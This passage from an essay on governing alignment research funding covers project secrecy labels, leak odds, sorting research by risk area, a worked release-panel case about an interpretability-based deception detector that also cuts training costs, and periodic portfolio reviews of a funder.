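Conjecture, a London company founded to work on alignment, published a simpler policy in 2022. It labels every project secret, private or public. Staff may discuss secret projects only with selected individuals and private ones only with selected groups. When in doubt, they ask the project leader or a coordinator. Because every project has a label, the rules apply even if nobody has noticed a danger, but only Conjecture's own staff choose the labels.

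Sharing a result with a few trusted people is a compromise, but a secret gets harder to keep as more people learn it. If each person has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others, a secret known to 20 people has a 67% chance of lasting the year, and one known to 60 people has a 30% chance.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, as it did with FrontierMath. It can also tempt staff at a public agency to use a release review to hide evidence that their best-known method doesn't work. The agency could limit this by allowing the panel to withhold a result only because of the risk of misuse or capability spillover, and by publishing the number of results withheld each year.

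It could also publish a digital fingerprint of each withheld paper, a short code computed from the file that does not reveal its contents. If the paper were published later, anyone could recompute the code and confirm that the text had not been altered. The researchers could then prove they had made the discovery first.

### Sorting research by area

Reviewing every result would be slow, so an agency might sort whole areas of research in advance. In 2025 Ben Bucknall and colleagues did this for a different purpose, to identify which kinds of AI safety research rival countries could work on together. For each area, they considered whether cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival a chance to do harm. They thought the most suitable areas included shared protocols and verification mechanisms, which let countries or companies check each other's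 claims about their AI.

The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities drawn up with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, adopts the idea. It compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete to sell aircraft but share safety information because neither gains when planes crash. Its examples of research that competitors might share include verification mechanisms, standards for managing risk, and some evaluations.

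An agency could let researchers in such areas publish without a full review, but it would need finer categories for evaluations. Researchers could immediately publish the level of hacking ability at which a company should take precautions, since that gives developers little help. A set of 500 hacking tasks with automatic scoring would need a review first, because developers could train on it.

Sorting research by area works only if the area predicts the spillover into capability. The induction-heads research would probably have gone into the low-risk category, but it later had spillover. So even researchers in a low-risk area should have to report a result that unexpectedly improves capability.

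### One result, step by step

Suppose an agency funds a team that wants to catch models learning to deceive. The team invents an interpretability method that shows what a model is learning from each text during training. The method also shows which texts teach the model nothing new, and skipping them cuts the cost of training by 10%.

The grant requires the team to report any saving of more than 2%, whether or not they consider it important. They report it and hold back their paper, but they carry on working because the research itself endangers nobody. A saving found on a small model may disappear on a larger one, so a second team then repeats the before-and-after test on a larger model and finds that the saving remains.

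The case goes to a panel of five: an interpretability researcher with no grant from the agency, an engineer who has trained large models but owns no shares in AI companies, a security specialist, an evaluator from AISI, and an economist. The team presents its evidence and leaves before the vote.

First the panel estimates the spillover. If training costs 10% less, the same budget buys 1/0.9, or 1.11, times as much of it. Suppose that the amount of computation used to train the best models normally grows fourfold each year. The time that growth of this kind would take to bring the same increase is:

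log(1/0.9) / log(4) ≈ 0.076 years

Publishing the saving could therefore bring each new level of training forward by about 28 days. If companies would have found the same trick within a year, this head start would disappear once they did.

The panel then compares its options:

| Decision | Main benefit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | Anyone can check and use the deception detector | Every AI company gets the saving |
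| Delay for six months | Companies get the saving later | Outside researchers get the detector later too |
| Share with AISI and two auditors | They can use the detector now | Few people can find its mistakes, and someone may leak the saving |
| Withhold | Companies learn nothing from the agency | Nobody outside the team can use the detector |
| Stop the project | The team finds no further savings | The detector never gets any better |

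Most members would like to publish the detector and keep back the saving, but a good engineer who read about the detector might guess the saving. The panel therefore gives a shortened paper to an engineer who knows nothing about the saving and asks for the cheapest training method the engineer can build from it in two weeks. If the engineer rediscovers the saving, the panel can't publish the detector without revealing it and has to choose among the options in the table. In this case the engineer doesn't find it, so the panel lets the team publish the shortened paper, shares the full version with AISI and the two auditors, and holds back the rest from publication for six months.

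A junior member of the team, who needs a strong publication to get a job, appeals. Three people from outside the agency, none of whom sat on the first panel, have 30 days to decide. Panel members who voted to release nothing should be able to appeal too, because otherwise every appeal would be an attempt to publish more. Nobody publishes until the appeal is over, since publication can't be undone.

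Six months after the appeal fails, the panel meets again. If someone else has published the result by then, there is no reason to keep it secret. Otherwise, any further delay requires a vote by the members, so that the result doesn't stay secret just because everyone has forgotten it.

The panel still has to judge whether a deception detector is worth up to four weeks of faster AI progress, which depends on Christiano's unknown *X*. But its members can write down their estimates, and a later panel can check whether they judged similar cases consistently.

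### Reviewing the whole portfolio

Even a careful release review can miss drift, because it considers one result at a time. Suppose ten other projects each cut training costs by 1.5%. None reaches the 2% that starts a review, but if the savings multiply, together they come to:

1 − 0.985¹⁰ = 14%

That is more than the single method that took up so much of the panel's time. A periodic outside review of everything the agency funds could add up these effects. It could also consider the research the agency doesn't fund, which no release panel sees. The reviewers could read rejected applications and ask why the agency had dropped a question and whether its criteria for success had changed.

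Reviewers should compare the agency with its original plan as well as with the previous year. An agency might start by spending half its money on safety questions with no customers, then reduce that share by a tenth every year. The share would never fall by more than five percentage points in a year, so each annual report would look reassuring, but it would be 30% after five years and 17% after ten. ARIA's ten-year review would catch this very late. A review every two or three years would fit better with the terms of its programme directors.

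NSF already does something similar. Every few years it invites a group of outside experts, called a Committee of Visitors, to judge the quality of a programme's decisions on proposals, including those it declined, and the balance of research it funded. NSF publishes the committee's report and its own response. However, these committees don't specifically look for capability spillover.

Nielsen's call for regular independent reviews is the closest proposal to portfolio review in AI, but it was about technologies rather than a funder's grants. The American biology policy lets the White House science office and other agencies periodically review a sample of studies, but only to check that funders apply the rules consistently.

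An alignment agency's reviewers would need access to confidential files, and none of them should hold its grants or hope to win one soon. The agency shouldn't choose all the reviewers. They could recommend changes but not order them, and the agency would have to respond publicly within a fixed time. If such a group had visited ARIA in the summer of 2026, it could have asked who, if anyone, was now paying for work to train an AI controller that provably meets a safety specification, and whether ARIA still thought someone should.
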